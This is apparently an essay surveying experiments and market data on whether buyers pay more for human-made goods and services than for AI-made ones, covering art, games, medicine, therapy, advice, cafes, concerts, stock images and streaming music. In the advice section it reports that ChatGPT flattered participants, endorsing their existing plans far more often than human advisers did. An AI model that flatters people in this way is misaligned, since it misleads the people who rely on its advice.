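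Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Buyers had noticed the information, and correctly remembered it for 93 percent of games when Conlon and Schwardmann checked. The comparison is rather imprecise, and the published statistics are also compatible with buyers offering up to 6 or 7 cents more for a game because a human designed it. Any such premium was still too small to make informed buyers offer more for the human-designed games.

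Nobody in this experiment made anything by hand. The human designers had ideas and typed requests, while an AI wrote all the code for both kinds of game. A buyer who would pay extra for a hand-carved bowl might reasonably not care that a person had sent three messages to a coding agent. The results are therefore better evidence about work that people direct than about work they do themselves. However, much office work is shifting toward directing AI, and the experiment gives little reason to expect a premium for that kind of work.

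### Auctions of prints and mugs

Human origin should be more likely to raise what people will pay for a physical object, since the owner can hang it on the wall and tell visitors who made it. The economists Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker set out to test this with small art prints at Newcastle University. Their plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2024), began with 100 public-domain images by human artists and 100 from the image generator Midjourney. They used online surveys to find images whose origin people could not guess. From those they would select ten human and ten AI images that people valued about equally when they didn't know the source.

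In the 2025 working paper *No silver lining*, Lane and his coauthors reported that buyers were indifferent to whether art was made by a human or by AI. They had expected the AI label to lower bids and the human label to raise them. They planned for 240 students to bid in groups of four, in ten second-price auctions each, with only one auction chosen at random to count. Half would bid on human art and half on AI art, and within each half only some would learn the origin.

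With 60 students in each of the four groups, however, the auctions could reliably detect only a fairly large premium. Bids in the lab had a standard deviation of £2.33, so a study of that size would usually detect a difference of about £1.20 per print but would often miss one of 50 pence. The researchers also removed pictures whose origin was easy to guess. This made the comparison fair, but it excluded any human art that was recognizably human, so the auctions could not have shown whether people pay for a personal style that no machine has matched.

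*Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a larger follow-up, moves the auctions online and adds mugs printed with haiku. It would place 252 people in each of four groups, enough to detect a difference of about 58 pence if bids vary as much as they did in the lab. Each bidder has £12 to spend. This time every bidder learns whether the prints or poems come from people or from AI, so a difference in bids could reflect either a bonus for human work or a penalty for AI work.

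The registration, *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich, 2026), dates these auctions to between 8 June and 17 July. On 23 July, Lane, Pickard and colleagues (2026) put a new working paper online, *A Silver Lining?*, which covers two domains, according to its subtitle. It probably reports the registered auctions, since the timing fits and the two domains could be prints and mugs. Its title no longer mentions indifference, but a title isn't enough to establish that there was a premium, or how large it was. A modest premium in the larger auctions would not contradict the lab result, because the lab experiment could easily have missed it.

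Human artists can also lose on quality in an auction. For *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned charcoal drawings of animals, minimalist logos and watercolor landscapes, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make versions of them. Participants graded the pictures for creativity and then bid on them, offering more for the AI landscapes than for the human ones. The AI had the advantage of working from human originals, which it would also have in a market where anyone can upload an artist's picture and ask for something similar.

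### What buyers might be paying for

Several of the usual explanations for the premium fit these paid experiments poorly, including the idea that buyers value effort. Sultana and colleagues found that the signs of effort people most often valued were videos of the creative process and records of the time spent on a work. In the first study by Conlon and Schwardmann, buyers already knew how much work it took to design a game because they had just designed three themselves, yet they showed no clear preference for human designers. Perhaps a few minutes of typing isn't the kind of effort that buyers value. Sultana and colleagues also found that signs of effort improved people's opinion of AI work, so sellers of AI art might gain some of the same appeal by showing how it was made.

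Concern for the maker's income did not help human work either, although participants gave it to Abel and Johnson as one of their main reasons for valuing human writing. Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers that the human designer would receive the amount they offered, and told others that their offer would not affect the designer's pay. Neither message changed how human games fared against AI games. Buyers might feel more for a local potter than for an anonymous stranger online, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that familiarity between producers and buyers could bring out a preference that labels do not.

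*The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity* (Dillion, Hester and colleagues, 2026) offers a more promising explanation for art. Its six studies found that people consider art more authentic when it seems to reveal its creator's experience, feelings and intentions. This would explain why Raj and colleagues saw a penalty for first-person poems but not for short stories, since readers of a poem about grief probably assume that somebody grieved. It would also explain why buyers don't care who designed a game of falling blocks. Abel and Johnson's results fit this explanation less well. Their readers had read a biography of the supposed author and found the AI version less authentic, but they offered about as much money for it.

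Music may be a stronger case for the effect of a label. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) takes its title from the result of an experiment by Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement. If listeners hear a song partly as a message from a singer, learning that there was no singer takes away more than an AI label would from a game. Still, listeners may not pay more for the music they prefer, since a streaming subscriber pays the same monthly fee whoever recorded the songs. ProMarket also points out that a million songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million streams, so producers of AI music can make money even if very few people play any one track.

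The most encouraging figures for human artists involve exclusivity. In Imas and Mandel's 2026 experiments with art prints, exclusivity added 44 percent to the value of human-made art and 21 percent to that of AI-made art. A $10 print would rise to $14.40 if a human made it and to $12.10 if an AI did. People may care less about owning the only copy of an AI picture because an AI can produce a near copy in seconds. But exclusivity also raised the value of the AI prints, so a good part of its appeal doesn't depend on who made them.

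Imas had already studied the taste for exclusivity with the economist Kristóf Madarász. In their experiments, people offered more for an ordinary good when the experimenters barred others from getting it, and auction bidders bid more when some of their potential rivals were excluded. In the Newcastle auctions, each group of four bid for its own copies of the prints, so winning a print did not make anyone its sole owner. This could be one reason why Lane and his coauthors found that bidders were indifferent, while Imas and Mandel found a gap, although the two teams' samples and methods also differed.

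Most of these experiments don't fairly test Veblen's explanation, that people pay more to display status. Paying three cents more in private for the end of a story doesn't display status to anyone. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that people might pay for human writing as a public signal of their values. The lack of a clear premium in private settings is therefore what Veblen would have predicted. It fits less well with Murray and Tersigni's view that people value the labor in a thing for its own sake, because they would then value it just as much in private. Experiments with mugs and prints come closer to a fair test of status, since guests can see these objects.

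Fuchs and colleagues' explanation, love, has been tested even less in experiments involving AI. Participants in the story, game and print experiments were buying for themselves, from strangers. None were choosing a gift for a parent or partner, the kind of purchase for which the 2015 study found the strongest preference for handmade things. People could be willing to pay more for human-made gifts for loved ones, and these experiments would not have detected it.

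### One small purchase and lasting demand

Even a clear result from one of these experiments would be hard to turn into a forecast, because the amounts are tiny and nobody knows how the premium changes with price. A constant 15 percent premium would add 3 cents to the price of a short story's ending and $300 to the price of a $2,000 table. People might care more about who made a table they will use for thirty years, or they might indulge the preference when it costs pennies and drop it when it costs a week's pay. Participants are also usually spending money the experimenters have just given them, which may make them more generous than they would be with their wages.

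These experiments also leave out price gaps. In a typical experiment, participants bid on one item at a time without seeing what the alternative costs, while a shopper sees both prices. Horton, White and Iyengar's results suggest that human work looks better beside AI work, but the comparison also makes it look expensive. An experiment that measures a premium of £1 cannot show how many people would buy a human print for £30 when an equally attractive AI print costs £3.

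Novelty can push early prices up or down. In November 2024 a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million, but that price is a poor guide to what later robot portraits will sell for. Similarly, the "AI" label could put people off now but matter little to them in ten years. The limited evidence doesn't suggest that this dislike simply fades with exposure. Abel and Johnson found that the label had a similar effect on people who were familiar with AI and people who were not. But they compared different people in the same month, and none of these experiments followed the same buyers for years as AI work got better and cheaper.

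A maker's living depends most on repeat customers, but a single purchase doesn't show whether the buyer will come back. A potter who clears $25 on each mug and needs $50,000 a year has to sell 2,000 mugs annually. If her customers each buy one a year, she needs 2,000 of them. If they love the mug but don't need another for five years, she needs 10,000. Both groups could make identical bids in an experiment that limits each person to one mug.

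## Evidence on services performed by people

Buyers could enjoy the prints, stories and games in those experiments without meeting the maker. The person performing a service is usually present, so a patient can see that the doctor is human without relying on a seller's word, as the buyer of a mug sold as handmade must. Services also matter more for oversight because they include medicine, law and teaching, and hospitals and courts will have more need than potteries for people who can check an AI system's work.

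Customers find it harder to tell online whether a person is serving them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a decision by text with either ChatGPT or another participant, and told them truthfully which it would be. Everyone assigned to ChatGPT believed what they were told, but only 64 percent of those assigned to a person did. Even patients who meet their doctor in a clinic can't see whether the doctor or a computer worked out the diagnosis.

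### Three reasons for preferring a person

People may prefer a human doctor because they expect better results, want someone to hold responsible if things go wrong, or value the human contact itself. Any of these reasons can make a customer pay more for a person today, but better machines would affect each reason differently.

Suppose a man pays a dermatologist $200 to examine a mole, then learns that a machine misses fewer cancers. If he switches to the machine, he was paying for results. If he stays because he could sue the dermatologist, the machine's maker could offer to compensate him for any mistake. If he then switches, he was paying for someone to take responsibility. If he still wants the dermatologist, he is paying for human contact.

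Only the preference for human contact is sure to survive better machines, because it doesn't depend on how well they work. A preference based on results disappears once machines get better results. The need for someone to be responsible may keep people employed for longer, but legislators can change licensing laws and companies can insure their machines. The preference for contact can still be too weak to change what people choose, as when a passenger who enjoys talking to taxi drivers takes a cheaper driverless car. Some customers would even pay to avoid contact, for instance so they don't have to describe an embarrassing symptom to another person.

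### Medical care

Some patients say they would accept worse information in return for a human doctor. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* reports on consultations in which people give consent to surgery. Participants chose between a doctor with less accurate information and an AI system with more accurate information but no contact with a doctor. They leaned toward the doctor, and the consultation didn't change their minds. Accuracy can't explain this preference, but responsibility might, since patients may want to question the profession that will operate on them. The finding is less certain because the published question labels the two options the opposite way round from the results.

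Health researchers more often use a *discrete choice experiment*, in which respondents choose repeatedly between packages of care that differ in features such as price, accuracy and who provides them. The researchers then infer how much of one feature people would give up for another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 of these experiments in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI covered, which suggests that people mostly care about results. But researchers can only rank the features they include, so an experiment that offers no human alternative can't show that people care most about having one.

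Two studies of Chinese patients varied who provided the care. In *Preferences of Patients With Tuberculosis for AI-Assisted Remote Health Management*, patients were more likely to choose a package led by a physician than one run by AI alone. They cared even more about cost, and raising the price from nothing to 25 or 50 yuan deterred many of them. Kidney patients in *Preferences for digital health services among patients with chronic kidney disease*, who did not have to pay for what they chose, valued adding a kidney specialist to a nurse's service at about 53 yuan and adding AI features at about 31 yuan. The 53 yuan is closer to a price for expertise than a premium for human care, because the nurse in the cheaper package is also human.

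*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* covers nine studies that asked patients about the choice between doctors and AI, and most patients wanted a doctor who uses AI. In one study, 166 of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening to screening by a doctor alone or by AI alone. Some patients would trust AI on its own if it were more accurate. Combining the two keeps doctors employed, but doctors could end up contributing very little to the diagnosis.

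Many people seem to want doctors to do the thinking themselves, as well as be present. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,276 adults, who judged a physician less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic if the description mentioned that the physician used AI, even for paperwork. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to between 3.15 and 3.32. This gives doctors who use AI a reason not to mention it, and a patient who pays extra for a doctor's own judgment can't easily find out whether it came from the doctor or from AI.

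The source of advice mattered less in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, which presented advice as coming from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in how credible people found the advice and about 1 percent in whether they thought someone should take it. Participants were judging advice for a character in a story, however, and might be pickier about the source of advice on their own health.

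### Empathy and therapy

Empathy offers the best test of whether people prefer human contact, because researchers can keep the words the same and change only who seems to have written them. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran this test in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to humans. People found those replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect was weaker among people who suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

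According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot would have answered immediately. Waiting isn't the same as paying, but it means giving up a faster answer, so this willingness is better evidence of demand than a high rating.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose whether a human or an AI would reply to them, and always told them the truth about the source. In three of the four studies, participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, and made this choice for each one. In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to one or two of them from the sources they had chosen.

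Participants chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference. Yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic, said these made them feel more heard, and thought the AI had put in more effort. The gap in empathy ratings was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and about 0.2 points when the writers were crisis responders and others whom the researchers had selected for quality.

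Better results don't easily explain these choices, since participants in the first three studies chose 16 or 20 times and could find out how good both kinds of reply were. Responsibility is also an unlikely explanation, because it matters little in a message of sympathy. The remaining explanations are a taste for human contact and a general dislike of AI, which Wenger and colleagues could not rule out. In either case, the preference did not depend on training, since people chose humans even though many of the human writers were students or online workers with no background in therapy. Demand like this might support many paid companions without supporting any psychologists.

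Psychologists seem to prefer advice they think comes from a human expert. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared unlabeled psychological advice from experts and AI. They couldn't tell which was which, and overall they preferred the AI's advice. But about 94 percent preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. That belief may have shaped their preference, or they may have assumed that the advice they liked better came from an expert, as viewers in the art experiments assumed that their favorite pictures were human-made.

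Other people would rather talk to a machine. In three experiments with 1,951 participants, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) offered a choice of telling an AI or a human stranger about a recent emotional experience. Between 63 and 76 percent chose the AI. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgmental. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people think about being judged, whereas the single written replies used by Wenger and colleagues did not.

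In two of the experiments, Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned participants to a five-minute conversation with the AI or with a person, regardless of which they had chosen. The AI's clear advantage in ratings came from people who had chosen it. But whatever their original choice, participants were more likely to choose an AI for the future if they had just talked to one (70 percent, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person).

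The same team worked with OpenAI on a longer study, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with, and whether they would choose a human. The share choosing an AI rose from 25 to 32 percent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82 to 77 percent. The shift was largest in the group that Shi and colleagues had told to discuss personal topics, where the share choosing a human fell from 83 to 72 percent, and close to zero in the group that discussed only impersonal ones.

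So people's preference for human contact can weaken as they use machines instead, even though no improvement in machines makes that preference irrational. At the end of the month, a large majority still wanted to talk to a human, which in this study could mean a friend, a therapist or a stranger. Shi and colleagues measured stated preferences, not whom people actually turned to. None of these experiments offered a therapist who had known the participant for years, which may be the hardest kind of human help to replace.

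### Advice, money and teaching

In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They found ChatGPT far more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more. ChatGPT also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with the humans' 65. It flattered participants more too, endorsing what they had in mind in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers.

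Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, but these differences could be due to chance. As with Abel and Johnson's short story, ratings were a poor guide to what people did with their money, though this time the ratings favored the machine. The human advisers were other participants giving free advice, so the experiment can't show how ChatGPT would compare with a good lawyer.

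Many people already take personal questions to chatbots. Shi and colleagues report that around 25 percent of people use AI for emotional support, and Maier and colleagues cite an Ipsos survey in which nearly one in five Britons had turned to it for personal advice. Not all of these people would otherwise have gone to a therapist or counselor. Shi and colleagues note that those who use AI for support often have no access to human support, so in many cases the chatbot replaces either nothing or a talk with a friend.

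Spending is an equally poor guide to how much advice AI supplies. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people about what they would pay to automate various tasks. The highest median amount was $8.99 a month, for workplace and professional support. Someone who replaces one $300 consultation a year with a subscription at that price spends about $108 instead. AI could therefore replace much of the advice people now buy while accounting for a small part of what they spend.

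Some of the demand for AI advice may be new. *LifeVal* (2026) ranked activities, including legal services, by what people said they would pay for AI help, and compared this with a ranking based on household spending, wages and other signs of how much each activity matters. The two rankings matched only moderately. People may, for example, value managing money highly but spend little on it directly. If a family that has never hired a financial adviser starts using an AI one, no adviser loses a client, although the family is then less likely to hire a human adviser later.

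In *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) describe a wealth manager who charges less for choosing investments, which software now does for a tiny fee, and more for the judgment that keeps a client from selling in a crash. They give no figures for what clients pay, but if they are right, the manager's work is shifting from choosing investments to coaching clients. A firm of such managers might keep all its clients and still, after a generation, employ nobody who could build a portfolio or spot a bad one.

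Demand for teachers could also continue without preserving their skill at explaining a subject. Parents might still pay a tutor to keep a teenager working at algebra long after software explains it better, but the tutor would then need patience more than mathematics. Schools also provide childcare and award qualifications, so families might keep paying for them without caring whether a person or software explains the material.

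### Cafes and taxis

Imas begins his essay with Starbucks because it replaced workers with equipment and then reversed the decision. In April 2025, after sales at established North American cafes had fallen by 1 percent, chief executive Brian Niccol told investors that the company had removed labor from its stores "with the hope that equipment could offset" it, and that this assumption was mistaken (BusinessWorld). Restaurant Dive (2025) reported that Starbucks was pausing the rollout of its Siren System, a set of machines for making drinks faster. In July, Starbucks promised customers "more warmth, connection, and care" (*Elevating Every Visit*, 2025).

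Sales did recover. In *Starbucks investments in coffeehouse partners are paying off* (2026), Mike Grams, the chief operating officer, wrote that the company had invested more than $500 million in its staff by the following April. He credited this spending with the first growth in both sales and profit in over two years. Sales at established American cafes rose 7.7 percent in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Starbucks Q4 revenue falls 4.5 pct, net income surges 408.8 pct* (2026).

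Imas takes the reversal as a sign that customers value the human element, and Starbucks partly agrees. But the company said in its *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that its new service model aimed for "throughput and connection", and throughput means serving more customers per hour. Grams told Fortune (2026) that extra staff at busy times had more time to read the labels on orders and so made fewer mistakes. Customers who come back because the line is shorter and the drink is right are paying for results, so a good enough machine could also attract them.

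Starbucks also kept using technology. Customer Experience Dive reported that the new service model combined extra staff with an algorithm for handling orders, and Starbucks has since added more software, including Smart Queue. The Siren System was meant to help baristas work faster, not to replace them. Customers therefore never had to choose between a barista and a machine, the choice that matters for Imas's argument.

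The recovery had other possible causes. Durbin (2026), in *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot*, mentions popular fall drinks and the growth of matcha into a $1 billion business. Starbucks had also closed 627 cafes in September 2025, and some of their customers may have moved to the remaining ones. Worldwide, the average bill rose by 5.2 percent and the number of purchases by only 1.8 percent. Customers may have been happy to pay more for friendlier service, or they may just have ordered more expensive drinks.

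Niccol's explanation to analysts was that people in every income group respond to "a little touch of luxury" (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, demand for human service is not limited to the rich, which would support Imas's view over forecasts in which only the winners from automation can afford it. However, Niccol was explaining the success of his own strategy to people who assess his company's value.

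Even on the most generous reading of the Starbucks evidence, the extra baristas earn wages and may make the cafes nicer, but they don't keep any rare skill alive. Restaurant Dive reported staff turnover of just "under 50%" as a record low for the company. A chain that can replace close to half its workers in a year and still sell the same drinks probably doesn't rely on skills that take years to learn.

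Taxis are in some ways a better test than cafes, because companies such as Waymo sell the same trip without a driver. But a difference in fares can have several explanations. Riders who pay more for a driverless car may want privacy, or may prefer a newer car and smoother braking. If driverless rides sell for less, the reason might be a longer wait or a less convenient pickup point rather than a wish for a driver. To isolate the value of human contact, a company could offer identical self-driving cars at the same fare, some with a friendly attendant on board, and let riders choose. Even if riders preferred the attendant, their preference would not help preserve driving skills, because the attendant would not need to know how to drive.

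### Concerts

Live music is the strongest market evidence that people pay for human performance. Recordings have been cheap for years and often sound better than the concert, but people still buy tickets. The concert promoter Live Nation (2026) drew 159 million fans to 55,000 shows in 2025, 5 percent more fans than the year before, and its revenue rose 9 percent to $25.2 billion. In mid-2026, it projected that attendance would grow 10 percent that year.

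Candelon and colleagues connect these figures to AI, arguing that the price of attending unique events kept rising as machine output became nearly free. Live Nation's accounts support a milder version of this claim. Its concert revenue per fan rose by about 4 percent in 2025, while the cheapest tickets at American venues cost about the same as in 2024. The company attributes its growth in attendance to stadiums and to markets outside the United States, so some of that growth comes from its expansion into new places. These changes could all have happened even if AI had not led fans to turn to concerts.

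A full arena is also weak evidence of how many musicians earn a living. A 60,000-seat stadium holds the same audience as 300 clubs with 200 people each. If every act has five members, the stadium employs five musicians for the night, plus any backing players and crew, while the clubs employ 1,500. Live Nation's audience at North American stadiums more than doubled in 2025. The company also says it invested nearly $15 billion in artists and shows. That comes to about $270,000 per show, but the average could combine very large fees for a few stars with very little for everyone else.

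Fans may be going to fewer small shows so they can afford stadium concerts, or stadium concerts may lead them to see more live music in clubs as well. Live Nation's totals are compatible with both possibilities. The difference matters a great deal to beginners, who need small shows to learn how to hold an audience.

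## Sales records, labels and the problem of proving human origin

Concertgoers can see who is performing, but people who stream a song or license a photograph usually have to rely on the artist or the website to tell them whether a human made it. Several websites now offer human and AI work side by side. Their records show what large numbers of customers did over months or years, which a single small purchase in an experiment can't show.

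### Stock images at a fixed price

Stock images are ready-made pictures that publishers and businesses license, for example to illustrate an article about gas prices. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a marketplace with almost half a billion images and videos in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Artists had to label any image made even partly with AI, and the company suspended artists it caught lying. It still banned AI from images of real brands, mainly because of copyright.

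The ban let Goldberg and Lam use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. The unaffected group shows what would probably have happened anyway, so the difference between the two changes estimates the event's effect. Goldberg and Lam used searches open to AI images, such as "tennis ball", as the affected group and searches for brands such as Starbucks as the unaffected group.

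Goldberg (2026) revised the 2025 paper's estimates in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, prepared for a talk at Northwestern University.

| Change in markets open to AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

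The 2025 paper's text gives the figure as 39 percent, but this is a logarithmic estimate that converts to about 48 percent. The growth in total sales is also uncertain because Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that every sale happened in the image's first month. When they spread sales over a more realistic period, the growth shrank to about 13 percent, while human-made sales fell by 34 percent. The fall in human-made sales is therefore much better established than the growth in total sales. On the 2026 figures, a market that would otherwise have sold 100 images sells 182, of which 72 are human-made.

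Buyers paid for a subscription, and every image cost them the same, so no premium for human work could appear in these records. But because human work cost no more, even a slight preference for it should have decided the choice between two equally suitable images. Sales of human-made images still fell by about 30 percent. Either many buyers had no such preference, or they found AI images that suited them better and cared more about that.

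The records can't show how many buyers would have paid extra for a photographer's work. Goldberg and Lam doubt that flexible prices would have helped human artists, because a cheaper AI image would have been even more attractive.

AI's share of new images rose furthest in niche markets, and Goldberg and Lam warn that production there was shifting almost entirely to AI. Yet human-made work declined more in larger markets. Human-made output fell by 25 percent and human-made sales by 38 percent in the larger half of markets, compared with about 13 and 23 percent in the smaller half. AI seems to have filled many niches that few people had supplied, and Goldberg's revised results suggest that human artists responded to AI by moving toward niches.

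Many artists also stopped before they had any AI images to compete with. The number of active artists not using AI fell by about 16 percent in the six months after the announcement. People deciding whether to take up photography presumably anticipate competition too, so fewer people could start learning it even before sales fall. Some of the later fall came from artists who switched entirely to AI and were no longer counted. They may still have earned a living on the site, but they were no longer practicing photography there.

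Among artists who still worked without AI, sales also became more concentrated. On a standard index of concentration, the change was roughly equivalent to a market going from seven equal sellers to five. Goldberg and Lam think most of the artists who left produced lower-quality work. Many of them were probably beginners.

Anyone selling a picture of a person needs a signed release from that person, which is harder to provide for an AI-generated face. In markets that mainly showed people, human-made output fell by about 17 percent, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. But human-made sales fell by just under a third in both, so the rule seems to have limited the fall in output but not in sales.

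### Illustrators and comic artists

Pixiv is a Japanese website where artists post anime- and manga-style pictures. In October 2022 the American company Anlatan released an image generator called NovelAI. It produced impressive single pictures but often changed a character's hair and clothes from one picture to the next, so it was much more useful for illustrations than for comics. By November, AI work made up about 22 percent of new illustration posts and 4 percent of new comic posts.

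*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists. Illustrators already on the site reduced their posts by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists. The reduction was 14.3 percent among those whose posts usually linked to a site where they sold subscriptions or books, and about 15 percent among the most prolific 1 percent. The least prolific half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped some of them with sketches or details.

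Each illustration also attracted about 30 percent fewer bookmarks, which users add to save pictures. Bookmarks don't measure sales directly, but they can affect income because many artists post free work to attract paying subscribers. The declines were larger for artists who drew characters from franchises where AI pictures were more common, so direct competition explains them better than general pessimism about AI does.

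Fewer than 0.5 percent of the established artists switched mainly to AI. Most of the AI pictures came from newcomers, who posted about 15 a month, while established illustrators posted 1.6. Pixiv showed users which pictures were AI-generated, and viewers may have slightly preferred the human ones. Among illustrations up to three months old, human ones received an average of 75 bookmarks a month and AI ones 63. At those rates, an AI newcomer's monthly output still attracts about eight times as many bookmarks as an established illustrator's. A modest preference for human pictures is not enough to maintain human artists' share of attention when AI newcomers post so many more.

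The comparison exaggerates what illustrators lost if some viewers moved from illustrations to comics. The data also end in March 2023, and image generators have since become much better at keeping characters consistent, so comic artists may have lost their protection.

Pixiv's records don't include prices, but those of a Chinese platform for commissioned art do. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studies that platform after an image generator leaked online and made anime-style pictures cheaper to produce. Compared with other styles, the average price of anime-style pictures fell 64 percent, orders rose 121 percent and revenue rose 56 percent. These figures can't all describe the same average order, since 121 percent more orders at 64 percent lower prices would reduce revenue by about a fifth. The growth came mainly from cheap personal orders, and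 established artists kept most of the market. If they did so by using the generator, their businesses survived but they may have been drawing much less.

### 3D models and music

CGTrader sells digital 3D models to game designers, architects and owners of 3D printers. Its figures are the most encouraging for human makers. According to its *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), AI-made models accounted for 17.6 percent of uploads between June 2025 and May 2026, but only 2.6 percent of purchases and 1.1 percent of revenue. The average AI model therefore sold for about 42 percent of the price of the average human-made one.

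The AI-generated models were also worse, so this price gap isn't a premium for human origin. In a survey of CGTrader's buyers of computer graphics, 20 percent said they had tried AI-generated models and found them not good enough, 7 percent used them only with heavy editing, and 5 percent said they worked well. The company's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, told Fortune that buyers want very high quality and so tend to prefer human-made models, "at least at this point" (Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*). Nobody has measured how much of the gap would remain if the AI-generated models were just as good.

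Comparing uploads with purchases also makes AI models look less popular than they are. Buyers choose from more than two million models that designers have added over many years, but CGTrader began accepting AI models only about a year before Fortune's report in August 2026. Most AI models had therefore been on sale for only a few months. Their share of purchases rose from about 1 percent to 3.5 percent during the year.

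In its announcement of the report, CGTrader told designers that human-crafted work had held its value. The company has an interest in keeping its designers loyal, and its other figures are worse. Purchases rose by 5.1 percent, but average prices fell by 9.7 percent. If those are the prices buyers paid, total revenue fell by about 5 percent. The number of models grew by 18.5 percent, so the average model would have earned about a fifth less. CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026) describes complaints from artists on CGTrader and its competitor TurboSquid that are consistent with this calculation. Prices fell most for the lowest-rated models, where, again, most beginners probably start.

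In music, the gap between uploads and listening has grown even wider. The French streaming service Deezer uses its own software to identify tracks that are entirely AI-generated. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that in April 2026 these made up 44 percent of new uploads, or about 75,000 tracks a day, up from 10,000 just over a year earlier. By October, according to Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the number was close to 90,000 a day, and on peak days AI tracks were more than half of all uploads. Yet they received only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

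Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. If the same was true in 2026, real listening to AI music could make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of streams.

However, Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so the low share partly reflects what Deezer chooses to promote. The company also sells its detection software, which gives it a reason to emphasize fraud. AI music does seem to reach listeners. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that in October 2026, nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 subscribers arriving from other services already had at least one AI track in their playlists. But in a survey of streaming users in eight countries, 74 percent thought they had none. The survey covered different people, and one AI track in a large collection doesn't show much interest in AI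 music, but some listeners are clearly mistaken about what they play.

### Why human work lost more in some places

Buyers wanted different things from these websites. A journalist who needs a picture of a gas pump wants one that fits the article, and few readers will ask who took it. An architect needs a 3D chair that works in a particular program, and a 3D print will fail if the file has a gap in its surface. Only about 4 percent of CGTrader's 3D-printing customers said that AI-generated models worked well.

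The quality of AI work also differed between the stock-image market and CGTrader. Goldberg and Lam estimated the quality of new stock images from the features of pictures that had sold in the past, and found that it rose after AI images arrived. CGTrader's buyers mostly thought AI-generated 3D models fell short. The stock-image market may therefore be a better guide to what happens once AI work is good enough, and CGTrader's designers may only have more time before it affects them. Since their customers complain about the quality of the AI files, the designers have little reason to expect them to stay once the files improve.

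Labels alone did not prevent the losses. The stock marketplace and Pixiv both told users which pictures were AI-generated, and human artists lost sales or attention on both. Deezer labels AI tracks but also refuses to recommend them, and human musicians have kept nearly all the listening there. Listeners might have ignored most AI tracks even without this policy. But Kim and colleagues also think placement matters, and suggest that websites put human and AI work on separate pages so that people looking for one don't end up with the other.

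Weak demand for new apps may also have more than one cause. The marketing professor Dennis Zhang told Fortune that AI coding tools had increased the number of new apps by about 160 percent by April 2026, while the number with more than ten reviews had dropped. Customers may value human effort, or inexperienced people may be using AI to make apps that aren't very good. Zhang's results aren't causal and can't separate these explanations.

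### Claims that buyers cannot check

Human origin is a *credence attribute*, a quality that buyers can't verify even after using the product. A shopper can see a mug's color before buying it and find out whether it leaks by using it, but may own it for twenty years without learning whether a potter made it by hand. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973, using repairs as an example, since a car owner often can't tell whether a part needed replacing.

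False claims can destroy the premium without changing anybody's taste. Take the shopper from the opening section who would pay up to 60 dollars for a handmade board and 25 dollars for a factory one that looks the same. If the shopper thinks that a fraction q of the boards sold as handmade really are, a reasonable limit for a board with that label is

25 + 35q dollars.

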